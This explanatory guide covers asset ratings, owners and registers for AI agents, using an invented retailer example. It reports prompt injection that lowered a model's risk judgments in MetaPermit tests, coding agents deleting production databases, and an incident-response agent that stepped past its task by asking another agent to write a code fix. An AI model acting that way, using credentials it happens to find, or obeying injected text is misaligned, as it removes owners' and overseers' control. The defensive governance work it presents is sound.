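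MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, developed crown jewels analysis to produce a short list of the most important assets. A team draws a map with the organisation's missions at the top, followed by the tasks each mission requires, the information and functions those tasks need, and the machines at the bottom. For each machine, the team asks which tasks would fail if it broke down or produced false results, and whether the failure would spread up to a mission. The few machines whose failure would affect a mission are the crown jewels. Unlike the high-water mark, this method forces people to choose among their assets.

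If the retailer works only from goals, it will also miss dangerous assets that serve no goal, such as the old refund endpoint or a forgotten copy of the customer database. It should therefore apply the three FIPS questions to all 460 entries as well, because they cover harm whether or not anyone still needs the system.

### What agents add to a rating

These methods measure how large a harm could be. With agents, it also matters whether anyone can reverse the harm, because an agent may finish before a person can step in. The coding agent in Mallett's report destroyed a database in nine seconds. The team should therefore rate actions as well as assets. Reading one order, changing its delivery address and deleting the order table carry different risks, even in the same database. A deletion is reversible only if there is a working backup that the agent can't also delete, and nobody can reverse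 a disclosure.

Clinton recommends removing irreversible actions from an agent's tools. If a company's worst fear is that an agent deletes the production database, administrators should remove the delete action from the connector but keep reading and searching. He warns that an agent with a browser or a command line could still delete the database another way.

An asset is also more sensitive if it holds credentials or controls other systems. Clinton's rule at Anthropic is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a separate proxy adds the real credentials to each request after it leaves the agent's environment. An attacker who took over that environment could not copy the credentials, but could still misuse the agent's connections during the session.

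Records that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. Suppose the retailer keeps two tables listed by customer number, one of delivery addresses and one of the dates on which customers have asked it to hold their parcels. Neither table is very sensitive alone, but together they indicate which homes will be empty next week. An employee would need a reason to join them, but an agent with access to both might do it while answering a question about late deliveries. The retailer can't rate every combination, since 460 systems form 105,570 pairs. It can limit the ratings to pairs that share an identifier, such as the customer number, and that a single agent can read.

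The last addition is how soon someone would notice misuse. In another invented example, an agent gets stuck in a loop and issues a £40 refund every minute through the old endpoint. If an alarm goes off after ten minutes, the company has lost £400. If a clerk spots the refunds after twelve hours, it has lost £28,800, and if someone finds them in the accounts after 30 days, about £1.7 million. Outages are obvious, but altered records and leaked files often aren't, so misuse of two assets with the same FIPS rating can do very different amounts of damage.

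Clinton's team covers much of this with four questions, published in July 2026, that it asks about every proposed agent:

- What content does the agent take in that an attacker could have written or altered?
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- What is the blast radius if the agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its users don't intend?
- What can the company observe, and can it tell the agent's actions from a user's?

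He shows how they apply to Anthropic's agent for technical emergencies. Everything the agent read was internal, so an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account to plant instructions. The agent could not edit or delete anything. The worst outcome the team could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted chat channel. Every action was recorded in the company's central security log, so anything unexpected would be noticed within minutes.

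When the newer model began sending code requests to another agent, the worst case became a log line appearing in a proposed code change. That was still mild, but it happened without any change in permissions, so the answer to the third question has to cover everything the agent can reach, directly or through other agents.

Clinton also says that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the agent-specific risk is near zero and the company should move quickly. That seems to understate the risk. In the Amazon case that @IT reported, the agent deleted a production environment while trying to fix a small bug, and the report mentions no attacker. An agent that only reads trusted material can still misjudge what its task requires, and the harm then depends on which assets it can reach.

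His quick estimate of blast radius, scope times severity, also needs some care. Based on his examples, severity could run from an anomaly (1) through an annoyance (2) and a data exposure (3) to a true incident (4), and scope from one file (1) to the whole organisation (4). A single file whose misuse would be a true incident then scores 4 (1 × 4), the same as an anomaly that everyone in the company sees (4 × 1), even though the file might contain the key to the payments database. The product works for a first sorting of proposals if the team measures scope by what an asset gives access to and reviews every top-severity item regardless of its score.

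### Passing ratings along dependencies

The retailer's build server turns source code into running programs. It holds no customer data, and the company could manage without it for a day, so the team rates it low for all three kinds of loss. But the server also tests new programs before release, and for those tests somebody once gave it a key to the payments database, which the team rates high.

Anyone who controls the build server can use that key. The coding agent comes close to controlling it, because the server automatically runs the tests that accompany each proposed code change. If the agent wrote a test that printed the server's stored settings, the key would appear in the test results, possibly before any colleague had looked at the change. The agent might do this without bad intentions, to find out why a test had failed.

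The server therefore needs two ratings. Its own rating covers the harm from losing or misusing the server itself. Its effective rating is the highest rating of anything it opens, directly or through further steps, including itself. Writing s(w) for the own rating of a node w in the graph of reach, the effective rating of a node v is:

e(v) = the maximum of s(w), taken over v itself and every node w that arrows lead to from v

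The team can calculate this in rounds, as it did with reach. Every node starts with its own rating. In each round, it takes the highest rating among its current one and those of the nodes its arrows point to. High ratings spread backwards along the arrows, from the payments database to the key and from the key to the build server.

Deleting and revoking the key would remove this path but might not lower the server's effective rating, because the server also builds the program that handles payments. Someone who could alter that program could have it read the database. The rating falls only if something outside the build server checks the finished program before it runs. Similar paths exist without any credential. If the checkout stops working whenever a small name server fails, whoever controls the name server can stop the checkout, so the name server takes on the checkout's availability rating.

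Effective ratings can bring back the problem with the high-water mark. In a well-connected company, nearly every system leads to something important in enough steps, so nearly every effective rating could be high. The team can counter this by passing along only the ratings that match what a credential permits. The order-database password lets its holder read all orders but not change them, so the repository with the old script takes on the database's confidentiality rating but not its integrity or availability ratings. If a high rating depends on an arrow the team has marked as merely possible, the obvious next step is to test that arrow.

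It also helps to record the two ratings side by side. If an asset's own rating is high, the company has to protect it. If only its effective rating is high, the company may be able to cut the connection instead, which is often cheaper. Here are five of the retailer's assets (all ratings invented):

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Own rating | Effective rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
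| Order database | High | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Old refund endpoint | Low | High | Low | High | High |
| Build server | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Public price list | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Test database of made-up customers | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The refund endpoint fits the scale badly because it stores no information worth stealing. The team treats an unauthorised refund as a false entry in the company's accounts, so it rates the endpoint under integrity. The rating is high because nobody knows the refund limit or monitors the endpoint. The team rates the order database only moderate for integrity because the company makes nightly backups that no agent can reach.

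The team gives 38 of the 460 known systems a high rating of their own. Passing ratings along the arrows raises the number to 140, mainly because dozens of machines store the same two administrator passwords. The company replaces these with a separate password for each machine, and 80 systems return to their lower ratings. Of the 60 still rated high, 22 are there only because of what they give access to. These include the build server and the staff wiki, though the wiki keeps its high rating only as long as the refund token on it works.

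### Labels from patterns and from language models

Rating 460 systems by hand takes weeks, and a larger company may have tens of thousands, which is a reason to automate the rating. Older tools search for patterns, such as a column named "salary" or a 16-digit number that passes the checksum used in payment-card numbers. This method is fast and gives the same answer every time.

Pattern matching produces false alarms because harmless data can have the same form as sensitive data. One 16-digit number in ten passes the card checksum by chance, so if the retailer used 16-digit order numbers, a tool that checked only the length and checksum would flag about a tenth of them as cards. It would also flag the made-up card numbers in the test database. The misses are more worrying, because a search for sensitive content can't find assets that are dangerous for what they do, such as the refund endpoint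 and the build server, which contain no customer names.

A language model can read a description of what a system does. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this while building SEAgent, an experimental system that blocks an agent's tool calls when information has taken a dangerous path. SEAgent relies on five labels for each tool: whether it acts on local, external or physical things; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the operation is; whether the output is personal; and whether the output might contain malicious text. The sensitivity levels are adapted from FIPS 199. An operation rates as high if it could cause irreversible harm, lose money or endanger someone, and the model's instructions add access to private data as another criterion.

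The researchers took 80 tools from InjecAgent, a collection of test attacks on agents. They gave the descriptions, inputs and outputs of each tool to o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and separately to human annotators. They then compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

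Kappa was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five labels. The published table of labels, which lists 79 tools, shows where the lower figure comes from:

| Sensitivity | Human annotators | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| High | 62 | 66 |
| Moderate | 7 | 5 |
| Low | 10 | 8 |

The model and the annotators agreed on 73 of the 79 tools, or 92%. But both rated most tools "high", so they would often have agreed by chance. Expected chance agreement is (62 × 66 + 7 × 5 + 10 × 8) / 79², or 67%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of (0.924 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674), or 0.77. A program that answered "high" every time would have matched the annotators on 62 tools, or 78%. Ratings again crowd at the top of the scale, this time in labels from human annotators.

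The model chose the higher level in five of the six disagreements. For example, it rated an indoor robot's movements high where the annotators chose moderate. It missed none of the 62 tools that the annotators rated high, but with a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The model rated only one tool too low, the one that opens web pages. The annotators considered it an executing tool of moderate sensitivity, because it could lead a user to a phishing site, while the model labelled it a reading tool of low sensitivity. SEAgent's main rule blocks writing and executing tools of moderate or high sensitivity once the agent has read unchecked text from outside. Under the model's labels, the rule would not block this tool, and a malicious message could send the browser to any site.

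The test was also easier than rating a company's own systems would be. Its tools have names like "BankManagerTransferFunds", so a model can infer what they do without any information about the company. It can't do that for a server called legacy-04. A newer model than o1 would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still need the graph to detect that somebody left a payments key on the build server, because no model can infer that from a description.

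SEAgent later stopped every attack in two benchmarks, but Ji and colleagues had replaced the model's labels with human ones wherever the two disagreed. The result therefore shows how well SEAgent works with correct labels, but not how much harm the model's labelling mistakes would have caused.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) assesses each tool call an agent proposes instead of relying on stored sensitivity labels. A language model judges whether the user wants an action at all, whether the request is clear, whether the risk is high or low, whether the tool serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments fit the request. Fixed rules then turn these answers into a decision. For example, a high-risk call on an ambiguous request fails. Risk is the closest equivalent of sensitivity, and a call counts as high-risk if it could do irreversible harm or disclose private data.

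A model answers the questions afresh each time, so its answers vary. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 queries 20 times with identical inputs. All five answers stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. The fixed rules can give the same decision for different answers, and the final decision stayed the same for 42% of the queries. When the same model decided directly whether to allow the call, its decision stayed the same for 32%.

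The researchers also tested whether an attacker could change the answers. They took 95 malicious calls and added text that revealed the rules to the model and told it what to reply. The risk answer moved from high to low in 17% of the calls. The rules still refused all 95 because the tools or arguments didn't fit what the user had asked for, but a company that relied on the risk answer alone could have let those 17% through. If people store the ratings in a register that the agent can't edit, text the agent reads can't lower them.

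Across 7,545 attack cases with the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit cut the share of successful attacks from 26.5% to zero, while the share of user tasks completed fell from 62.4% to 50.1%. These figures describe the whole system, and Ma and colleagues didn't compare the five answers with human judgements, so their results don't show how often the risk answer was right.

The two projects disagree on what is risky. MetaPermit's instructions to the model list browsing a web page as an example of a safe action, whereas SEAgent's annotators rated it moderate. Neither is plainly wrong, because the risk depends on what else the agent can do and how much the company would mind if something went wrong. Someone at the company has to settle such questions before a model can apply the answers.

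Ji and colleagues recommend that developers or service providers label their own tools where they can, because they know how the tools work. Where that isn't possible, they suggest that a model propose labels and a person correct them. At the retailer, the engineer who runs the build server knows which keys are on it, and the finance manager knows what a leak of payment data would cost. Either would probably get the rating wrong alone, so both need to check it, whoever signs it off. To focus their time, the company can run the model several times on each asset and send them the assets whose ratings differ between runs. They should also check every asset that holds a credential but is rated low, since the model can give the same wrong rating every time.

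### What a wrong label costs

If the retailer rates a harmless system high, someone spends a few hours on a needless review and an agent may have to wait for approval. If it rates a dangerous system low, nobody looks at it again until something goes wrong. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the asset really is highly sensitive. Flagging the asset costs (1 − p) × F on average, and leaving it costs p × M. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever:

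p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm cost £200 and a miss cost £100,000 (both invented figures), the threshold would be 200 / 100,200, or about 0.2%. The company should then flag any asset with more than about a 1-in-500 chance of being highly sensitive.

The rule would flag almost all 460 systems. The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but each one does more harm as their number grows. People who have to approve a hundred harmless requests a day stop reading them, and then a high rating no longer protects the assets that deserve it. The low threshold makes sense for deciding which assets a person should review, but the retailer can require much better evidence before it gives an asset a lasting high rating. MetaPermit, by Ma and colleagues, similarly treats a single call as high-risk and refuses it if the model's answer is unreadable. The retailer could likewise treat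 a newly found system as highly sensitive until someone has rated it, with a deadline so that the provisional rating doesn't become permanent.

Ratings also tend to fall over time because a false alarm blocks somebody's work and brings a complaint the same day, while a miss does not. In one benchmark, SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks in which the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest preventing such blocks by labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and their instructions for the labelling model classify everything published directly from public channels as unfiltered. The change would remove the two false alarms but also let planted text through.

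The retailer has to check some of the systems that nobody complains about to find underrated ones before they cause harm. It could draw 60 at random from the 400 that it did not rate high and have people rate them again without seeing the old ratings. If they find no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 400 should have been rated high, though that could still mean nearly 20 systems. If they find three, the best estimate is that 20 of the 400 are underrated, and the team should look for what the three have in common before it draws another sample.

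## Assigning owners and keeping the register correct

Although the retailer now rates its old refund endpoint high, nobody there has the authority to decide whether to close it. The security team could switch it off today, but might break something another department relies on. The engineers can explain how it works, but not how much fraud the company would accept to keep it running. Every entry in the asset register therefore needs an owner with the authority to act on its rating. Entries also need upkeep, because staff change jobs and agents change faster than people update the register.

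### Who decides what

Four people have a say when the support agent looks up an order, including the asset owner and the technical custodian of the order database. The asset owner is the head of orders. She decides who may use the database and for what, approves its sensitivity rating, and is accountable for both decisions. The technical custodian is the administrator who keeps the database running. He decides how to enforce her decisions, for example by creating a credential that allows reading orders but not payment details. He may cut off access in an emergency, but he shouldn't grant it on his own, because how much risk the company accepts would then depend on how well he resists pressure from colleagues in a hurry.

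The agent's owner is the customer-service manager. She decides what the agent is for, which tools and model it uses, and when it should stop, but she has to ask the head of orders for access to the database. The agent acts on behalf of the clerk who gave it the case. He chooses the task and can't give the agent more authority than he has. If a timer starts the agent instead of a clerk, the agent's owner takes the clerk's place.

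Companies tend to neglect limits on what the agent itself may do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to files on every company device. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Checking the employee's rights would have prevented this, as would an owner of the logs who had refused to let a patching agent delete them.

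Microsoft separates similar roles under different names in Entra Agent ID, its service for giving agents their own identities. The "owner" is a technical administrator who configures the agent and manages its credentials. The "sponsor" is a business representative who decides whether the company still needs the agent. This is the nearest match to the customer-service manager. A sponsor can disable an agent but can't change its settings. All of Microsoft's roles attach to the agent, so a company could fill every one of them without recording who decides about the order database.

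People disagree about who should answer for harm an agent causes. Jason Meller, a vice-president at the password-management company 1Password, argues in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* that whoever authorised the agent's access should be accountable, regardless of who typed the instructions. Clinton holds that an employee who uses a personal agent is accountable for what it does, as for anything else done with their credentials. He finds accountability ambiguous when an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

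The two views conflict less if each person answers for the decision they made. If the clerk tells the agent to export every customer's orders, he is responsible. If he asks about one lamp and the agent exports everything, the head of orders has to explain why she approved a credential that covers every order. Meller's view suits his company's business, since it is building a product that ties each credential to the person who authorised it. His view is still sensible, because the person who grants access can refuse beforehand, while the clerk usually can't see what else the credential gives access to.

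### Tracing a lost owner

Some assets have nobody in any of these roles. A company can usually find a candidate from four records, which point to different people:

- The deployment history names whoever last released a new version. These people built or maintained the asset but may never have decided what it was for.
- The bill shows which department pays, which is often the best clue to the asset owner.
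- The on-call rota lists who gets a phone call when the asset fails, and so points to the custodian.
- The access log names the last administrator who changed a setting or restarted the machine. That person may have no responsibility for the asset, but somebody probably asked for the change.

The team that last released the refund endpoint (the details are again invented) no longer exists. Customer service pays for its server, legacy-04, without knowing what it does, and the server is not on any on-call rota. But the access log shows that an engineer restarted it eighteen months ago, and he remembers doing so because someone in finance had complained that a job had failed. Finance uses the endpoint once a quarter to refund unspent gift-card balances.

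The search needs a deadline, or people will put it off every week to do more urgent work. The retailer allows ten working days for an asset rated high and thirty for any other, counted from the day the asset enters the register.

It also needs a rule for disputes. Customer service pays for legacy-04 and finance uses it, but neither wants to own it. Under the retailer's rule, the owner is the head of the department that would bear the loss if someone misused the asset. A false refund is a false entry in the accounts, so finance owns the endpoint. If the departments still disagreed after five working days, the executive above both would choose, and the department that pays would act as owner in the meantime. The same rule applies when two teams claim an asset, usually because each wants control of the data. Until someone settles the dispute, an agent needs both teams' approval.

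Until an orphaned asset has an owner, the safe default is to let no agent use it. The custodian of legacy-04 can enforce this on the server by refusing connections from the machines that run the company's agents. Little is lost, since nobody ever approved the agents' access, but this won't stop an agent that runs on an employee's laptop. Other programs keep working, and the custodian logs every request they make. If the deadline passes without a candidate, the head of security becomes the temporary owner and reports the number of such assets to the executives each month, so that they notice if it grows.

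Switching off an orphaned asset immediately is risky because an infrequent job may still depend on it. If the retailer had logged requests to the refund endpoint for only 30 days, it would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the quarterly job. Logging for 100 days would have caught that job but could still miss one that runs once a year. After the logging period, the custodian can switch the asset off for an hour during the working day, with someone ready to restore it, and see whether anyone complains. If nobody does, the custodian switches it off for a whole day before retiring it and revoking its credentials.

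### Central assignment or declaration by each team

A security team that assigned all the owners itself would apply one standard and cover the assets that nobody claims. But it doesn't know what most of the assets do, so it would have to interview somebody about each of the retailer's 460 systems, and new agents would have to wait while it did. Clinton observes that people go around security when the approved route is slow, and that most unofficial use of AI starts this way.

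Teams that declare their own assets know the details the register needs and can enter them as they work. But they have reasons to leave assets out, because owning one brings reviews and blame, and they won't declare assets they have forgotten. If a team can both approve access and record it, the record may be the only check. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* reports that 34% of IT and security leaders surveyed by the identity-security vendor Delinea said the most recent AI access at their organisation came from a business team without oversight or from an employee without formal approval.

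Central approval often means approval by the IT department. IRONSCALES, an email-security vendor, surveyed 501 American IT and security professionals at organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. IT was the main approver of agents and their connectors at 78% of the organisations, and security at 6%. Among organisations that had had an incident involving an agent, 39% said an employee had given an AI tool access that security would have refused. The survey doesn't compare organisations where IT approves agents with those where security does, so it can't show whether a larger role for security would have prevented those incidents.

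The retailer should let teams declare their assets and have the security team deal with what they miss. Each team names an owner when it deploys something, and the deployment fails if the owner field is empty. The security team sets the deadlines, assigns owners to assets that have none, and checks a sample of the declarations. Microsoft's software enforces part of this by requiring every new agent identity to have a sponsor. If a user creates one without naming a sponsor, that user normally becomes the sponsor. But people can fill in a required field without anyone taking responsibility for the asset. The sponsor may just be the person who created the identity, and Microsoft also allows groups as sponsors, whose members can each assume that someone else is paying attention. The retailer therefore asks for one named person and a deputy.

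Clinton describes a similar compromise at Anthropic. Compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents, such as one that reads vendors' answers to security questionnaires, but did so on an internal platform where the company could see the agents.

### A register entry, field by field

OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist of first actions for security managers. Besides the list of agents, with their owners, purposes and reach, it asks which actions an agent can complete without another decision, how hard these are to reverse, what can influence the agent's choices, and how responders would stop it. That gives one entry for each agent. An asset register needs the same facts arranged by asset, so that the finance manager can see every agent that might issue a refund. The retailer's entry for the old endpoint looks like this:

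| Field | What it records | Old refund endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A fixed code and the names people use | A-0417, "legacy-04 refunds" |
| Purpose | The business activity that needs it | Quarterly refunds of gift-card balances |
| Asset owner | Who decides on access and rating, with a deputy | Finance manager; payments accountant |
| Technical custodian | Who runs it | Platform team |
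| Rating | Three kinds of loss, own and effective rating, reason | Confidentiality low, integrity high, availability low; own and effective rating high; refund limit unknown |
| Credentials | Identifier and expiry, never the secret itself | Refund token RT-1; never expires |
| Approved agents | Which agents the owner allows | None |
| Agents with a path to it | The path, and whether a test has confirmed it | Coding agent, by the token on the wiki (confirmed, now blocked at the server); agents on staff laptops (possible) |
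| Completed effect | The worst an agent could finish before anyone else decides | Any number of refunds |
| Outside influence | Untrusted text that could steer those agents | Web pages and outside code that they read |
| Reversal | How to undo misuse, and how fully | Ask customers to repay; partial at best |
| Stopping | Who can cut off access, and how | Platform team: end the agent's session and revoke RT-1 |
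| Evidence | Where to find a record of use | Server log, kept for 100 days |
| Open actions | What has to change, who will do it and by when | Platform team to replace RT-1 before the next quarterly run |
| Confirmation | Who last confirmed the entry, and when it lapses | Finance manager, 2 March; lapses 31 May |

The company needs to keep the list of approved agents separate from the list of paths agents can take to the asset. If it merged them into one field called "access", the entry would read "none", because finance approved no agents, and the register would no longer show the route through the wiki. Only a person can fill in the list of approved agents, but the company can generate the list of paths from the graph of reach, which also keeps the asset entries consistent with the agent entries.

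The stopping field contains two steps because OpenAI warns that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Some organisations in Delinea's survey could revoke a credential immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*.

### What the 2026 surveys can show

The security companies 1Password, Arrakis Security and Delinea published figures in 2026 that suggest few organisations keep records like this. All three sell products for the problems they measured.

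*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering, and they responded between 26 May and 3 June. The survey found that agents accessed unapproved data at 41% of organisations and could reach roughly twice as much data as they had approval for. The second finding appears to compare how many respondents named each type of data as accessible with how many named it as allowed, so it doesn't mean that agents opened twice as many files.

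The respondents also disagreed about who is held accountable in practice for what an agent does. Team or department leaders came first with 24%, followed by the person using the agent (19%), company leadership (17%) and the security team (13%), while 5% named the agent itself. When asked who *should* be accountable, 65% gave a different answer from their first. This is the survey's most useful result for a company assigning owners, because a survey can measure opinion directly. Respondents are less reliable on what agents reach. A third of the IT and security staff said they had no idea how many agents or other non-human accounts their company used, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess.

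Arrakis used activity records, rather than asking people, to examine thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. The dormant agents kept their credentials and connections, and someone outside the company could have started about a quarter of them with an unsigned web request. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said nobody removes such agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

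Quarterly schedules can make healthy agents look abandoned, but they can't produce the 76% figure alone, because an agent that runs every 91 days has been idle for more than 60 days only about a third of the time. They can't explain any of the 44%. The larger doubt is whether Arrakis's customers resemble other companies, since they may have bought the product because they had lost track of their agents. Arrakis also classes integrations as sensitive by type, and includes marketing platforms, so its finding that 70% of agents had a sensitive connection is weak evidence about possible harm.

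The Delinea survey covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 employees outside IT, in eight countries and at firms with at least 500 people. Of the leaders, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on which data AI could access, but only 51% said their organisation checked access against the policy in real time. Only 19% had noticed the most recent case of an agent exceeding its access scope as it happened. Just 36% could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it, and 42% had no automatic way to remove access when a session ended. Among the employees, 76% had bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems.

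In Delinea's (2026) headline figure, 87% of organisations reported that an AI tool had accessed sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year. That is more than double 1Password's 41% for what sounds like the same thing, which shows how much the result depends on the question. Delinea counted suspected cases, and about a quarter of the leaders who reported a case had not confirmed one. It also asked about AI tools in general and surveyed larger firms in more countries. With 1,000 respondents, 1Password's figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin assumes a random sample and doesn't account for the wording or for who chose to answer.

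A company therefore can't use either survey to estimate how likely its own agents are to exceed their approval. The surveys support a weaker claim, that written policies are much more common than the means to enforce them. About half of Delinea's respondents admitted that they didn't check access in real time, even though they had little reason to make their own departments look bad.

In a second survey by Delinea (2026), 95% of 1,000 senior finance and finance-technology leaders in the US and UK were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit. But 26% reported audit findings that had recurred in consecutive years, and 25% had findings that had stayed open for at least three years. Only 22% had a single named owner for each application in one system of record.

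Independent figures on ownership are hard to find. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers an assessment of 100 commercial agents by independent researchers, who concluded that a single hostile document could take over nearly all of them. The researchers rated the products, not how companies manage them. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which 1Password cites, found credential abuse in 39% of breaches, more than any other action it tracked. That supports keeping credentials in the register, but it doesn't show how many of the abused credentials no longer had an owner.

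The retailer can get a better figure for itself in an afternoon by picking ten recent times an agent read sensitive data and trying to find out who authorised each one.

### The incident-response agent

An entry in the register can become wrong even if no one changes a permission. A well-documented case is the agent for technical emergencies that Clinton describes. Anthropic built it because engineers called at two in the morning spent much of their time on routine work, such as opening a chat channel, finding the right colleagues and writing everything down. The agent could read logs without personal data and post in Slack, the company's chat system, but it couldn't change permissions or contact outside addresses.

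In November 2025, the team switched the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. Immediately afterwards, during an incident, the agent recognised the root cause in a stack trace, a record of what a program was doing when it failed. That completed the agent's task, but the engineer had not yet arrived.

The team later read the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked. The agent noted that it had done what it was asked and that the human wasn't there, and considered fixing the problem itself. It had no access to the code, but another agent at Anthropic did. That agent takes requests through Slack, writes code changes and uploads them for human review. The emergency agent asked it for a fix, and a person reviewed the result before it went to production.

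Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions instead of relying on what today's model can't do, and that such limits work even when the agent's behaviour is unpredictable. Anthropic kept the new behaviour, and its agents now regularly pass work to each other during incidents while people watch the channel.

The second lesson depends on the fact that human review before production limited the second agent's work, not the emergency agent's. If the second agent had been able to release its own changes, the same Slack message would have altered production before the engineer arrived. Clinton's account also comes from the company that makes the model, and it covers a case that ended well.

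The route depended on one agent being allowed to post in Slack and another being allowed to take requests there. Permission to post let the first agent talk to people, but also let it give work to any agent that took requests in Slack. Each permission was reasonable on its own, so an owner who reviewed only one could have missed the route. A register that listed paths as well as approvals would have shown the emergency agent under the code repository as soon as both agents were in Slack, whichever model they ran on.

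A company can also test a new model before switching to it by replaying old tasks in a safe copy of its systems. This finds common behaviour more reliably than rare behaviour. If an agent did something new in one task out of 100, a replay of 50 tasks would miss it 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and the company would need to replay about 300 tasks to reduce that to 5%.

### Events and expiry dates

OpenAI's checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment. It doesn't name a change of model, which was the only thing that Anthropic's team changed, so the retailer adds that to its own list:

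| Event | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|
| An agent gets a new model or tool, or a connector update | The agent's owner replays old tasks and updates its possible actions |
| Two agents become able to exchange messages | Both agents' owners review what each could ask of the other |
| Someone creates a credential or widens its scope | The custodian updates the paths; the asset owner approves or refuses |
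| An owner leaves or changes department | Their manager names a successor before the last day |
| An asset starts to hold a new kind of data | The asset owner rates it again |
| An agent misuses an asset, or nearly does | Both owners correct every entry on the path |

Other software can report most of these events. A nightly comparison with the personnel list finds owners who have left, and the identity provider records new credentials. Clinton recommends automating a company's risk register because a register that people review once a quarter can't keep up with systems that change more often.

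Some changes happen gradually, with no single event to prompt a review. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company checks its procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the procurement agent and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments.

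Every entry therefore also has an expiry date. The retailer's owners confirm the 60 systems whose own or effective rating is high every quarter, and the other 400 once a year. That makes 640 confirmations a year, which take about 107 hours at ten minutes each. Owners may start to click "confirm" without reading, so the form hides the current list of approved agents and asks the owner to name them from memory. A wrong answer leads to a proper review.

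If an owner doesn't respond, the request goes to their manager, and after another week agents lose access to the asset. Staff and other programs keep theirs. The register has to send a warning to the agents' owners as well as the asset owner, because access that expires without notice can also cause damage. One network administrator in the survey Atwell reported described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired and nobody knew the agent was using it.

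Agents need their own expiry dates. The retailer records how often each agent should run and disables any that misses two runs in a row. Disabling every agent after 60 idle days would catch many of the dormant ones that Arrakis found, but also some that run once a quarter.

### Random spot checks

Owners can confirm entries that are wrong, so someone else has to check a random sample. The checker calls the listed owner without showing them the entry and asks what the asset does, who may use it and whether they accept responsibility for it. The checker then compares the agents listed in the entry with those in the logs, and tests one agent's path to the asset in a safe copy.

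Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% sure of noticing if five or more of its 60 high-rated systems have a wrong entry. If exactly five are wrong, 55 are right, and the chance that the first system the checker draws is a right one is 55/60. One right entry is then gone, so the chance for the second is 54/59, and so on. The chance that a sample of n contains no wrong entry is the product of n such fractions:

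P(no error found) = 55/60 × 54/59 × … × (56 − n)/(61 − n)

| Systems checked | Chance of missing all five errors |
|---|---|
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 26 | 5.1% |
| 27 | 4.3% |

The retailer has to check 27 of the 60. Small groups always require checking a large share, but at half an hour each, these checks take less than two working days a quarter. For the 400 other systems, the reviewers can check ownership on the same random sample they draw to look for underrated assets.

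If the checker finds an error, the team should ask how it arose before correcting the entry. A single wrong owner may be an oversight. If three wrong entries all name people who moved to the new warehouse, the company should check every asset those people owned, because the register probably never received the transfers from the personnel list.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a working password or key but opens nothing. The system that appears to accept it raises an alarm whenever anyone tries it. The retailer might leave one on the wiki page beside the refund token and another in the old script that contains the order-database password. Each decoy is different, so an alarm shows which one someone used, and the login attempt shows which machine it came from.

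Decoys can catch misuse that ordinary monitoring misses. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that when someone misuses a trusted agent, the audit logs look legitimate because the agent is acting under its own identity. Monitoring software that detects departures from normal use may therefore miss it. Decoys have no normal use, so a single attempt to access one is reason enough to investigate.

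The company can also use an alarm to correct the register. If the coding agent's machine tries the wiki's decoy credential, the path from that agent to the wiki's credentials changes from possible to confirmed. If the attempt comes from an agent that the entry doesn't list, the entry is wrong. The agent may have had no bad intentions, since an agent that lacks access may try any credential it finds to finish its task. The company also has to exclude its own secret scanners from the alarms, because some of them test the keys they find. It should keep the list of decoys where agents can't read it.

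The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because a decoy detects use but not reading. The agent in GitGuardian's test declined to use the credentials it found, so decoys would not have raised an alarm. Suppose an agent at the retailer opens the wiki page once every five days on average. If agents tried the decoy on half of those visits, an alarm would sound about every ten days, and only 5% of months would pass without one. If they tried it on one visit in 50, 89% of months would pass without an alarm, even though agents were still reading the real token beside the decoy.

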